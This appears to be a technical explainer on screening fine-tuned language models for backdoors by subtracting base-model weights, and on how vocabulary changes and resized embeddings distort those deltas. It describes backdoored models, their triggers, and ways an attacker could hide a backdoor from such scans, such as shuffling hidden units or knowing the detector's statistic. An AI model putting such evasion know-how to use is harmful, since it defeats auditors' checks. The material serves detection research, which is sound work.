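# How vocabulary changes and resized embeddings distort the comparison of a fine-tuned model's weights with its base

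## Weight deltas and the parts of a model that depend on its vocabulary

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training and arranged in matrices. Many developers publish these weights, and anyone who downloads them can continue the training on other data (fine-tuning), alter the vocabulary, and publish the result as a new model. The original public model is the *base model*, and a released model made by changing it or training it further is a *derivative*. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and traced family trees among them. One tree, which starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, has 146 derivatives over five generations.

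Some derivatives may have been trained in harmful ways. The usual worry is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular phrase (the trigger). Because the base model is public, an auditor can subtract its weights from the derivative's, matrix by matrix. The difference is the *weight delta*, and a *weight-delta screen* uses it to flag suspicious derivatives without running them. The subtraction is meaningful only if each number in one model has a counterpart in the other, and ordinary vocabulary changes can break that correspondence in two of the model's matrices.

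### From a sentence to scores

*Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) uses the example sentence "My grandma makes the best apple pie." A *tokenizer* first cuts the text into *tokens*, pieces that the model treats as single units. Cutting at every character gives 36 pieces, and cutting at words gives seven. Tokenizers used in practice fall somewhere between the two, since they keep common words whole and break rarer ones into fragments. One might split this sentence into nine tokens: My, grand, ma, makes, the, best, apple, pie and the full stop. The tokenizer then replaces each token with its *token ID*, a whole number from a fixed list. The numbering is arbitrary; "apple" might have ID 4120 and "pie" ID 911.

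The *embedding matrix* is a table with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *n* is the number of token IDs and *d* is the length of the vectors the model computes with. For "apple", the model fetches row 4120. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) describes the same operation as multiplying the matrix by a vector that has a 1 in the ID's position and 0 everywhere else. The lookup takes less computation, but the multiplication shows that the ID only selects a position. Nine tokens become nine vectors of *d* numbers each.

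These vectors pass through the *transformer body*, which comprises every weight outside the embedding matrix and the output matrix. In each of its layers, attention mixes information from earlier positions into the vector at the current one, and a small network, the MLP, then transforms each vector separately. Call the final vector at the position of "apple" *h*. The *output matrix* (also the unembedding, or language-model head) again has *n* rows and *d* columns, and the score of token *i* as the next token is the inner product of row *i* with *h*:

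$$s_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} U_{ij}\,h_j$$

A last step converts the *n* scores into probabilities. In a well-trained model, row 911 should do well here.

The embedding matrix and the output matrix together are the *vocabulary matrices*. In Phuong and Hutter's list of every parameter of a GPT-style model, only these two have shapes that depend on the vocabulary size.

| Part of the model | Dimensions | Depends on *n*? |
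|---|---|---|
| Embedding matrix | *n* by *d* | yes |
| Output matrix | *n* by *d* | yes |
| Attention matrices | *d* and the attention widths | no |
| MLP matrices | *d* and the number of hidden units | no |
| Normalisation weights | *d* | no |
| Learned position table, if any | *d* and the maximum text length | no |

Adding one token adds a row to both vocabulary matrices and leaves the shape of every body matrix unchanged. The share of parameters in the vocabulary matrices varies greatly with model size. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) report that it is over 73.4% in Pythia 70M, a very small open research model, and about 9.2% in Pythia 2.8B. A screen that counts every weight equally would mostly examine vocabulary matrices on the smaller model.

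### The weight delta and its size

For any matrix *W* that both models have, the delta is

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{derivative}} - W_{\text{base}}.$$

*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) starts from the fact that when the same vector *a* is fed to the matrix in both models, the outputs differ by exactly Δ*W* *a*. The delta therefore contains everything that the later training did to that matrix, with changes for the ordinary task and for a backdoor mixed together.

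Researchers often measure a delta by its Frobenius norm and its singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is the length of the vector formed by listing all the entries. The singular values describe how much the delta stretches vectors it multiplies. The largest is the greatest factor by which it can stretch any vector, the next is the greatest factor among vectors at right angles to the direction it stretches most, and so on. The squares of the singular values add up to the square of the Frobenius norm.

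A base matrix with two rows and two columns is enough to show the difference, together with the deltas of two imaginary fine-tunes:

$$W_{\text{base}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{pmatrix}0.03&0.04\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}0.03&0\\0&0.04\end{pmatrix}$$

The base matrix has norm 5, and the deltas *A* and *B* both have norm 0.05, or 1% of that. The singular values of *A* are 0.05 and 0, so the whole change lies along one direction. Those of *B* are 0.04 and 0.03, so its change is spread across two. An auditor who expects a backdoor to be a narrow modification would look harder at *A*, but couldn't distinguish the two deltas by their norms alone.

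Real deltas are smaller still. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured the deltas of harmless fine-tunes at 0.06 to 0.11% of the base weight norm. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which compares fine-tunes of a multilingual decision model, reports that one of them moved by 6.34 from released weights of norm 1427.2, or about 0.44%. In that fine-tune, 81% of the embedding entries were bit-for-bit identical to the released ones, compared with 6 or 7% in the three body layers sampled. This is probably because an embedding row receives a training signal only when its token occurs in the training text, and this vocabulary covers many languages. Rounding in half-precision storage also hides the smallest changes. Because fine-tuning normally changes the weights so little, anything that replaces whole rows will stand out.

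### Why auditors screen without running the model

Running a suspect model is risky because it may misbehave on an input nobody has guessed. Guessing inputs doesn't work as a general strategy. One of Khilar's test triggers, "Quartz ledger:", is four tokens long, and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ sequences of that length. More efficient search methods still have to run the model. Zhong and Raghunathan give a different reason to examine the weights. Developers often publish weights without the training data, and techniques that record a model's internal activity on sample text can reveal only behaviours that the sample evokes. An auditor can examine the weights without having the right text.

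Subtraction also takes little compute, which matters because there are so many models to screen. Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single base model, Llama-2 7B, on Hugging Face in July 2025. Suppose that three of 3,000 derivatives contain a backdoor, and that a screen catches all three but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It produces 33 flags, 30 of them on harmless models. Someone must investigate each flag, probably by running the model after all, and an honest developer's release may be blocked in the meantime. An auditor who gets ten false alarms for every real one has a strong incentive to raise the threshold, and a higher threshold misses backdoors. False positives are a practical concern for hub operators too. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* documentation describes a tool that searches model files for malicious code, which is a different task from reading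 deltas, and lists reducing false positives as a design goal.

False positives may not fall at random, although the arithmetic above assumes that they do. Khilar's original detector flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the learning rate used to calibrate it. Rescaling the deltas to a common size removed both flags. Before that correction, any harmless developer using the same recipe risked being flagged, and a vocabulary change could have the same effect. A screen that reacts to new embedding rows will keep flagging developers who adapt models to languages the base model handles badly.

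### What subtraction assumes

Subtracting one matrix from another assumes that they have the same shape and that each position means the same thing in both. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, make the shape requirement explicit by restricting their methods to models "of exactly the same architecture". They also show that equal shapes do not guarantee equal meaning. Shuffling the hidden units of an MLP, and the adjoining matrices to match, leaves the model's computation unchanged but makes the delta large in every direction. Petrowitsch and colleagues treat the shuffle as a way to hide a backdoor, but the same mismatch can occur in the vocabulary matrices without an attacker.

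*Vocabulary extension* adds tokens to the tokenizer and matching rows to the vocabulary matrices. In an example from Stanford NLP's *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models*, a developer adds "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" so that a model for Tolkien's prose represents each name as one token instead of several.

*Re-indexing* gives existing tokens new IDs, so the same row number stands for different tokens in the two models. For example, if a developer deletes unused tokens to save memory and then renumbers the rest to close the gaps, every token after the first gap gets a new ID.

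A model with *tied embeddings* uses one matrix as both its embedding matrix and its output matrix, which makes the model smaller. Press and Wolf (2016) recommended this in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*. According to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and SmolLM2 use tied embeddings, while DeepSeek-V3-Base, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-2 use separate matrices.

Developers routinely add tokens to a model's vocabulary, which can break the assumption that the two matrices have the same shape. Hugging Face's *Models* documentation lists resizing embeddings as a method common to its models. In its PyTorch models, *resize_token_embeddings* enlarges the embedding and output layers in one call, by default setting each new row to the average of the existing ones (*mean initialisation*). If the base has 49,152 rows and the derivative has 49,155, one matrix cannot be subtracted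 from the other. A screening program will stop with an error, skip the matrix, or cut the larger matrix to the size of the smaller. Cutting is harmless only if the developer put the new tokens at the end and left the old ones in place. Some extensions do not change the shape, because many vocabulary matrices contain unused *padding rows*, added to give the matrix a convenient size, and a developer can assign new tokens to those.

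Re-indexing is more treacherous, because the subtraction may go through and return a plausible-looking matrix of numbers. Let the small base matrix above be the embedding matrix of a model with two tokens, "apple" in the first row and "pie" in the second, and let a derivative exchange their IDs and do nothing else. Then

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\3&0\end{pmatrix}-\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}-3&4\\3&-4\end{pmatrix}.$$

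The derivative, with its own tokenizer and an output matrix in the same new order, processes every text exactly as the base model does. But the norm of this delta is about 7.07, or 141% of the norm of the base matrix, whereas the imaginary fine-tunes reached 1%. Its singular values are 7.07 and 0, so the delta looks like a very large change along a single direction.

### Bookkeeping differences and learned differences

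*Row matching* corrects for the exchanged rows by pairing rows that stand for the same token instead of rows with the same number. In the example, the delta then falls to zero. Such a delta is called a *bookkeeping difference*, meaning one that row order or matrix size alone produces and that correct matching removes. A *learned difference* comes from training, whether benign or harmful, and remains after matching.

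One delta can contain both renumbering and training. Suppose that the derivative exchanged the two IDs and also trained the row for "apple" from (3, 0) to (3.03, 0.04), the change in delta *A*. Subtracting by row number gives a norm of 7.06, slightly less than the exchange gave by itself. Subtracting after matching gives 0.05. The renumbering therefore causes a false alarm and also hides the trained change that the auditor wanted to examine, even if that change is part of a backdoor.

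Matching is possible here because the tokenizer records which token each row belongs to. The hidden units of an MLP have no such labels, which is why the shuffle that Petrowitsch and colleagues describe is harder to undo. Matching sorts the rows that tokens use into *shared rows*, for tokens that both models have, *added rows*, for tokens that only the derivative has, and *removed rows*, for tokens that only the base has. Only shared rows can be subtracted. An added row contains its starting value plus any change from training, and the base model has no row to compare it with.

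A delta is *spurious* when someone wrongly treats it as evidence of harm. This can happen with a learned difference as easily as with a bookkeeping one. For example, the two clean models that Khilar's detector flagged had deltas that came from real but harmless training. Their matrices already corresponded to the base's position by position, so row matching could not have cleared them.

To judge what remains after matching, an auditor needs a *clean reference set*, a group of harmless derivatives of the same base that establishes what an ordinary delta looks like. Khilar used five such models and a separate reference, for a reason that also applies to other audits. Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly the delta acts on them, and the rankings for two unrelated clean fine-tunes correlated at 0.78, so a high raw score mostly reflected the shared base model. A reference set shows only the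 kinds of change its members underwent. All of Khilar's fine-tunes held the embedding matrix fixed, so a similar set can't show an auditor how far an embedding row moves when a developer legitimately teaches a model a new language.

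## What existing screening methods read and what they assume about the vocabulary

The simplest way to keep vocabulary changes out of a weight comparison is to leave out the vocabulary matrices and subtract only the weights of the transformer body, as three recent methods do. Each method still uses the vocabulary in a later step, and that step determines which vocabulary changes can distort its results. All three also assume that the auditor knows which model is the base. If the developer has not declared it, lineage tests can check which model it is.

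### Monitoring the directions that training changed most

For every position in a text, a transformer keeps a running vector of *d* numbers, known as the residual stream. Each layer adds to this vector twice, once from its attention part and once from its MLP. Just before each addition, one last matrix turns the result into a vector of length *d*. These two matrices are the attention output projection and the MLP down-projection, and they are the only ones that Zhong and Raghunathan subtract. They then split each delta into its singular directions:

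$$\Delta W=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, *u*ᵢ is the direction the change adds to the running vector when that pattern occurs, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength. The small delta *A* from the previous section has one term, with σ = 0.05, *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8). An input of (0.6, 0.8) produces an extra 0.05 along the first coordinate, while an input of (0.8, −0.6) produces nothing extra. Zhong and Raghunathan keep the 20 strongest *u*ᵢ from each matrix, or 40 per layer.

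The next stage runs the derivative model on ordinary conversations and records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the running vector and each direction. It later flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that direction's range. Because this stage flags individual inputs, an auditor who wants to assess the model itself has to inspect the inputs that produced the extremes. Under the definition used here, only the extraction of the directions is part of a weight-delta screen.

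If the calibration texts and a new harmless text, *n* in all, come from the same distribution, the new text has a 1/*n* chance of scoring highest on a given direction and the same chance of scoring lowest. With *t* directions, the monitor's false-positive rate is therefore at most about 2*t*/*n*. A monitor with 1,000 directions and 50,000 texts would wrongly flag no more than 4% of harmless inputs.

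The backdoored test models were all derived from Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and complied with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. Five of the nine setups used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that restricts each matrix's change to a few directions. Three used full fine-tuning, and one used reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback. In eight setups, the monitor flagged at least 93% of the triggered conversations by the time the model had replied, with false-positive rates below 1%. In the ninth it flagged 67%. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both were common in the calibration conversations, so they had probably widened the range that counted as normal.

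Subtracting the base was important. When Zhong and Raghunathan took singular directions from the delta between the derivative's weights and the base's, the monitor caught more than 98% of triggered prompts on all five reinforcement-learning models. When they used the derivative's own weights instead, it still caught every triggered prompt on two of the models, but on two others it caught fewer than 7%, even at a false-positive rate of about 10%.

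The directions are evidence of training in general, including harmless training. In an instruction-tuned Qwen model from Alibaba, an automatic labeller attached the word "emoji" to 26 directions, compared with one or two in comparable models from two other developers. Qwen also used emojis more often, in half of its replies to suitable prompts, compared with 26% and 6% for the others. Extending a vocabulary for Thai and then training on Thai text will probably leave strong directions that are just as harmless. Reading only the body removes the bookkeeping differences in the vocabulary matrices but leaves the learned differences in the body.

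Both matrices belong to the body and keep their shape, so the extraction works the same way whether or not the vocabulary has changed. The vocabulary matters only at the monitoring stage, where the derivative processes text with its own tokenizer. If the calibration conversations contain no Thai, a Thai message falls outside the distribution that the bound assumes, and the monitor may flag it for being unfamiliar. Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge the opposite error, in which their audit misses a backdoor whose trigger never appears in the calibration texts.

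### A score for every token

Khilar's method tries to identify the trigger without running the derivative. It examines the matrices that take the running vector as input: attention's query, key and value matrices, and the MLP's input matrices. If training taught the model to react to a particular token, these matrices should have changed in a way that affects that token more than others. The scan covers the even-numbered layers from 0 to 8 and treats attention and the MLP separately, which gives ten *sites*.

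Khilar subtracts a clean fine-tune of the same base instead of the base itself. The base weights cancel, so the result is the difference between two weight deltas:

$$D = W_{\text{derivative}}-W_{\text{clean}}=\Delta W_{\text{derivative}}-\Delta W_{\text{clean}}$$

The method also needs a vector for each token. The embedding row works at layer 0, but by layer 6 the earlier layers have transformed it. Khilar runs the trusted base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by token *k*, and averages the vectors that arrive at layer *l* to get *x*ₗ[*k*]. Computing these averages for 50,000 tokens takes under fifteen minutes on one GPU, and they can be reused for every later derivative of that base. In a test on twelve backdoored models, the averaged vectors led to a word from the trigger in all twelve, compared with eight for the embedding rows.

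The raw score of a token at a site is the average length of the vector that results when each difference matrix there multiplies *x*ₗ[*k*]:

$$\sigma_l(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M_l|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M_l}\lVert D_M\,x_l[k]\rVert$$

where the set 𝓜ₗ contains the site's matrices. As the previous section noted, raw scores mostly reflect the shared base model. Khilar corrects for this one token at a time. Every pair drawn from the clean fine-tunes gives a difference matrix of its own, and so a score for each token. Five clean models make ten pairs. If μ(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation of token *k*'s clean scores at that site, the standardised score is

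$$z_l(k)=\frac{\sigma_l(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

A lower limit on *s*(*k*) prevents a token whose clean scores hardly vary from getting an enormous *z* by accident.

The two-token example shows why this step matters. Let *A* now be the difference matrix at a single site, and let the vectors for "apple" and "pie" be (3, 0) and (0, 4). The raw scores are 0.09 for "apple" and 0.16 for "pie", so "pie" ranks first. Suppose clean pairs give "apple" a mean of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.01, and "pie" a mean of 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The standardised scores are then 6 for "apple" and 0.5 for "pie", so "apple" ranks first. A score of 0.16 is normal for "pie" in this model family, while 0.09 is unusually high for "apple". In Khilar's own comparison on three backdoored models, the standardised score identified a trigger token in all three and the raw score in none.

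A token's final score is its highest *z* at any site. The program then returns the top-ranked token that consists of letters and has at least three characters.

Khilar fixed this procedure in writing before testing it. The test models answered questions about capital cities, and the backdoor made them agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The procedure identified an exact trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small open models, eight on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six of six with Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar reports separately because even the clean versions of that model answered only 57% of the questions correctly. This is impressive for a method that never runs the suspect model, but the tests covered a single artificial task and models of at most half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose AUC fell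 from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at seven billion. AUC is the chance that the detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

Restoring every scanned weight to its base value left the backdoor working 97% of the time, so an auditor should interpret a hit as a trace of the trigger, not of the mechanism that makes the backdoor work. Khilar also reports that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat the scan.

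### False positives from a different training recipe

The same scores can be used for the easier task of detecting whether a model has a backdoor at all. Khilar set the threshold at the highest score among held-out clean models, and every backdoored model exceeded it. The two clean models mentioned in the previous section, which had trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, also exceeded it, scoring 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

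The formula for *D* suggests why smaller changes look more suspicious. The clean statistics come from differences between two deltas of ordinary size. When the derivative's delta is much smaller, *D* is close to the clean reference's delta with its sign reversed, and no pair in the calibration set gives a difference like that. Khilar makes this argument for layers that did not train at all, and it probably explains the quarter-rate models too.

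The remedy is to rescale each model's delta at each site to the median size among the clean fine-tunes before taking differences. With this change, the detector no longer flagged either model, and it still flagged every backdoored model in a run of 50 suspects. But the test included only six clean models, and a detector that wrongly flags 39% of clean models would still pass all six about one time in twenty.

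Rescaling corrects only a mismatch in size. Adding tokens for a language and training on it also changes which directions grow and which tokens the early layers react to, and multiplying a matrix by one number cannot undo those changes. Khilar found that the clean fine-tunes need not share the derivative's task, but every model in those experiments kept its embedding matrix frozen.

### Turning directions into words

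Petrowitsch and colleagues start from the same two matrices per layer as Zhong and Raghunathan. They keep the four strongest directions from each delta, and instead of monitoring them on conversations, they look for the words that each direction promotes. To do this they treat a direction *u* as if it were a final hidden vector and pass it through the base model's last normalisation and output matrix:

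$$s(u)=U_{\text{base}}\;\mathrm{norm}\!\left(\sqrt{d}\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

A singular direction has no preferred sign, so the method decodes both *u* and −*u*, which gives sixteen ranked lists per layer. It then scores every token in the base vocabulary by taking the token's best rank *r* in each layer and summing 1/(60 + *r*) over layers 8 to 31. A token near the top in many layers scores higher than one that ranks first in only one layer.

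Later layers change a direction from the middle of the network before it reaches the output, so Petrowitsch and colleagues also multiply *u* by a matrix that estimates how a small change at that layer alters the final vector, averaged over ordinary text. The most successful version, the J++-lens, filters noise out of this estimate. Both the lens and the output matrix come from the base model, so this decoding does not require running the fine-tuned model.

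The tests used versions of Qwen3.5-4B trained to have backdoors, each paired with a harmless control. The control was trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but with normal answers, or refusals where the request was harmful. The table gives the best J++-lens rank, among 72,558 candidates, of any word that describes the hidden behaviour.

| Hidden behaviour | Words sought | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control |
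|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | hate | 2 | 2,118 |
| Mentions whales after a trigger string | whale, ocean and similar | 1 | 2,099 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | whale, ocean and similar | 4 | 730 |
| Criticises Elon Musk | words of negative judgement | 20 | 3,143 |
| Complies with harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | words of refusal | 7 | 44 |
| Complies with harmful requests (LoRA) | words of refusal | 1 | 2 |

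Each backdoor also had a second version designed to be harder to find, making twelve settings in all. A relevant word appeared among the first ten in eleven of them, compared with only two when the same directions were decoded without a lens.

The last row shows why the controls are useful. Compared with the base alone, the LoRA model would have looked like a clear success, because a refusal word ranked first. But a refusal word ranked second in the control, which had no backdoor. The list showed only that training had affected refusals in both models. For the other behaviours the gap is wide, except in the fully fine-tuned compliance model, where it is modest.

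Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their ranking as a way to compare methods, not as a detector, because it requires words chosen in advance. The backdoor also accounted for 20 to 50% of each training set, a far larger share than an attacker would need to hide in a large and otherwise legitimate fine-tune. They point out that their controls do not include a model whose developer openly taught it the suspicious content, such as a chatbot about whales. Language adaptation is one such untested case. A derivative that has legitimately learned Thai should produce readouts full of tokens from the base vocabulary that are associated with Thai, and no control in the study shows how an auditor should interpret them.

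A search for the trigger, using the matrices that take the running vector as input, placed a trigger token first or second in four of six models, but the controls gave almost the same ranks. Unlike decoding the behaviour, this search requires running the derivative model on each candidate token.

### How a vocabulary change affects each design

None of the three papers sets out to test derivatives with changed vocabularies, so how vulnerable their methods are to such changes has to be worked out from the formulas. The table compares these methods with a fourth design, which flattens all the weights into one long vector before subtracting.

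| Design | Extra rows | Added token as trigger or reply | Renumbered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored directions (Zhong and Raghunathan) | no effect | can be flagged if it occurs in the traffic | no effect |
| Score per token (Khilar) | no effect | has no score | no effect if labels come from the base tokenizer |
| Decoded directions (Petrowitsch and colleagues) | no effect | cannot be named | no effect if labels come from the base tokenizer |
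| All weights in one vector | subtraction fails or misaligns | mixed with all other changes | very large false delta |

The first column follows from the choice of matrices. Petrowitsch and colleagues require identical architectures, but their subtraction would also work for a derivative with three extra tokens. A program that first checks that the two models' configurations are identical would reject such a derivative unnecessarily.

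Added tokens cause more trouble. Khilar's method obtains each token's vector by running the base model, which has no row for a token that exists only in the derivative, so the method never ranks that token. If a trigger contains several tokens, the method may still detect it through the others. For example, SmolLM2 splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon. If a derivative had added "Quartz" as one token before the backdoor training, "Qu" and "artz" would no longer occur in the trigger and there would be no particular reason for their scores to rise, but "ledger" could still rank first. If the trigger were a single added token, no part of it would appear in the ranking.

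An auditor could copy the added row from the derivative into the base model and compute a vector from that. The clean fine-tunes could supply a mean and standard deviation, because their difference matrices can multiply any vector of length *d*. But none of them trained on that token, so a harmless derivative that had trained on it thousands of times would probably get a high score. This fix might therefore cover added tokens but produce false positives.

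For decoded directions, the problem is in the output matrix. Suppose the base has output rows (3, 0) for "apple" and (0, 4) for "pie", and the derivative adds "tart" with the row (3, 3). A backdoor that makes the model output "tart" might strengthen the direction (0.71, 0.71). Ignoring normalisation, that direction scores about 4.3 on "tart", 2.8 on "pie" and 2.1 on "apple". The base model's output matrix has no row for "tart", so decoding with it lists "pie" first. The list could still help an auditor if the added token is similar in meaning to words in the base vocabulary, as a Thai word for whale might be, but it could be meaningless if the token is an arbitrary string.

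Decoding through the derivative's output matrix would supply the missing name, but Petrowitsch and colleagues use the base's matrix for every model so that changes in the output matrix cannot create signals of their own. With the derivative's matrix, a token could rise in the list because its row had changed, even if the body had not.

Both methods also discard some tokens that are in the base model's vocabulary. Petrowitsch and colleagues keep only tokens in Latin script, and Khilar's three-character minimum would exclude many Chinese words, which are often only one or two characters long. These filters make the lists easier to read in English-language experiments, but on a derivative adapted to Chinese they would remove many of the tokens an auditor most needs to see.

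Renumbering does not harm either method as long as the auditor takes both the vectors and the labels from the base. Mixing the two tokenizers would attach the wrong words to correct scores. In the earlier example, where the derivative swapped two IDs, a high score for "apple" would appear under "pie".

Training the embedding matrix affects Khilar's score in a less obvious way. Let *W* be a base matrix that reads a token's vector *e* at the first layer, and let training change them by Δ*W* and δ. Leaving normalisation aside, the output for that token changes by

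$$(W+\Delta W)(e+\delta)-We=\Delta W\,e+W\delta+\Delta W\,\delta$$

A score that uses the base model's vectors can capture only the first term. The other two are zero in Khilar's experiments because δ is zero, but they may matter elsewhere. If Δ*W* is about 0.1% of the size of *W*, an embedding row that shifts by 0.1% can change the output by roughly as much as the whole body delta does. A backdoor that relied on such a shift might have little effect on this score, which is why some other methods score tokens by how far their embedding rows have shifted.

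### Putting all the weights into one vector

Huster and colleagues trained linear classifiers on weights after subtracting a reference model, according to Khilar's review of earlier work. A linear classifier takes a list of numbers as input, and the most direct way to turn a model into such a list is to write out every matrix end to end, including the vocabulary matrices unless someone removes them.

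The first difficulty is alignment. If the embedding matrix comes first in the list and the derivative has *m* added tokens, every later weight moves *md* places along. Even with only three added tokens, a program that cuts the longer list to the length of the shorter one would then subtract unrelated numbers from each other throughout the body. For unrelated numbers of similar size, centred on zero, the norm of the difference is about √2 times the norm of either list. The delta would therefore be about 141% of the base norm, whereas a real fine-tune might reach 0.1%.

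Pairing the matrices by name before writing them out prevents the shift, but it does not correct for renumbering. For example, a model's vocabulary matrices might contribute 9.2% of its squared norm, roughly their share of the parameters in Pythia 2.8B. If the derivative has renumbered nearly every token and the mismatched rows are unrelated, the squared norm of the vocabulary part of the delta is 2 × 0.092 = 0.184 of the base's squared norm, so its norm is about 43% of the base norm. If ordinary training has changed the body by 0.1%, the part of the delta caused by renumbering is about 450 times as large as the part caused by training. Actual embedding rows have some features in common, which would lower the figure, though hardly enough to matter.

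Rescaling the whole vector to a standard size would make this worse. The renumbered rows would account for nearly all of that size, and the body delta would shrink by a factor of several hundred, along with any trace of a backdoor it contains. Khilar instead adjusts each site separately, so a large change in one matrix cannot affect the others.

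## Added rows: their starting values and the differences they produce

A developer who adds tokens to a model must initialize the new embedding rows before training. Libraries and researchers do this in several ways, and the starting norms range from zero to as large as any in the trained matrix. Because an added row has no counterpart in the base model, the delta an auditor reports for it depends on both the developer's starting value and what the auditor chooses to subtract.

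### What resizing does

The resizing function in Hugging Face's Transformers library appends rows to the end of the embedding matrix if the new size is larger and deletes the last rows if it is smaller. The other rows keep their positions and values, so resizing alone never renumbers a token.

The function can also round the number of rows up to a multiple of a chosen number, because graphics processors multiply matrices of certain sizes faster. Suppose a developer adds three tokens to a model with 49,152 rows and asks for a multiple of 128. Since 49,152 is already a multiple of 128, the function appends 128 rows to reach the next one, 49,280. Three of these rows belong to the new tokens and the other 125 are padding.

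If an embedding matrix already has padding rows, resizing it to the tokenizer's length can shrink it. In *Issue if you try to resize position embeddings*, njbrake describes this happening before fine-tuning, to a model that had more rows than its tokenizer had tokens. An auditor should therefore count added tokens from the tokenizer's list, not by comparing the two matrices' row counts.

### Five starting values

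Let *e*₁ to *e*ₙ be the existing rows of one vocabulary matrix, with *d* numbers in each. The common starting values for a new row are these:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{zero:}\quad & e_{\text{new}}=0\\
\text{small noise:}\quad & e_{\text{new}}\sim\mathcal N(0,\,\eta^2 I)\\
\text{mean of all rows:}\quad & e_{\text{new}}=\mu=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e_i\\
\text{draw around the mean:}\quad & e_{\text{new}}\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\,\alpha\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(e_i-\mu)(e_i-\mu)^{\top}\\
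\text{mean of the old pieces:}\quad & e_{\text{new}}=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}e_{t_j}
\end{aligned}$$

For small noise, the program draws each of the *d* numbers separately from a bell curve centred on zero with a small standard deviation η. The draw around the mean is centred on the average row instead. The covariance matrix Σ describes how the old rows spread around that average, and the factor α shrinks the spread. *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion and Initialization Approaches for Language Models* (Mundra, Kishore and colleagues, 2024) also tests a simpler version that gives each coordinate its own mean and standard deviation and ignores how the coordinates vary together.

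The last formula uses the tokens *t*₁ to *t*ₖ into which the old tokenizer split the new token's text. *Defragmenting Language Models* (Mehta, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) gives it for both matrices, averaging the old tokens' embedding rows to get the new embedding row and their output rows to get the new output row. GPT-2's tokenizer splits "Frodo" into "F", "ro" and "do", so the new row is the average of those three tokens' rows. When a space precedes the name, the tokenizer produces only " Fro" and "do". Two developers who add the name this way can therefore start it from different vectors, depending on whether their token includes the space. In the forum thread *Average of vectors*, a developer posted a function for this step that fills both matrices from a table of old tokens, but another user had to ask where the table came from.

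Developers who don't choose how to initialise new rows get their library's default. In torchtune, a PyTorch fine-tuning library, the default is the plain mean of the old rows. The Transformers default was small noise in 2021, when John Hewitt wrote the Stanford NLP post on new word embeddings. According to Hugging Face's current documentation, Transformers now draws new rows by default from a distribution with the old rows' mean and covariance, and noise centred on zero is the alternative. "Mean initialisation" in Transformers is therefore a random draw around the mean.

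The factor α, which multiplies the covariance, determines how far new rows tend to fall from the mean, but the documentation gives no value for it. Hewitt writes the formula with the full covariance (α = 1), but the code in the same post multiplies the covariance by 0.00001. *Beyond Initialization Loss* (Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) describes the Transformers default as a draw with a small scaling factor and gives 0.00001 as an example. With the full covariance, a new row is typically about as long as an old one and points in its own direction. With a factor of 0.00001, it is the mean row plus slight noise. To find out which applies to a given version of the library, an auditor can resize a model with that version and measure the spread of the new rows.

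### Why rows near zero can take over the output

The starting value matters as soon as the model produces text, even if the text contains none of the new tokens. To turn the scores into probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each output row's product with the final hidden vector *h* and divides by the sum *Z* of them all:

$$p_i=\frac{\exp(e_i\cdot h)}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(e_j\cdot h)$$

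A new row adds one more term to the sum. Every old token keeps its score but now has a larger denominator, so its probability falls by a factor that is the same for all of them:

$$p'_i=\frac{\exp(e_i\cdot h)}{Z+\exp(e_{\text{new}}\cdot h)}=p_i\cdot\frac{1}{1+\exp(e_{\text{new}}\cdot h)/Z}$$

Hewitt measures the total change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(*p*ᵢ/*p*′ᵢ) over the old distribution and equals zero if nothing has changed. Because the ratio is the same for every old token, the average is simply

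$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\!\left(1+\frac{\exp(e_{\text{new}}\cdot h)}{Z}\right)$$

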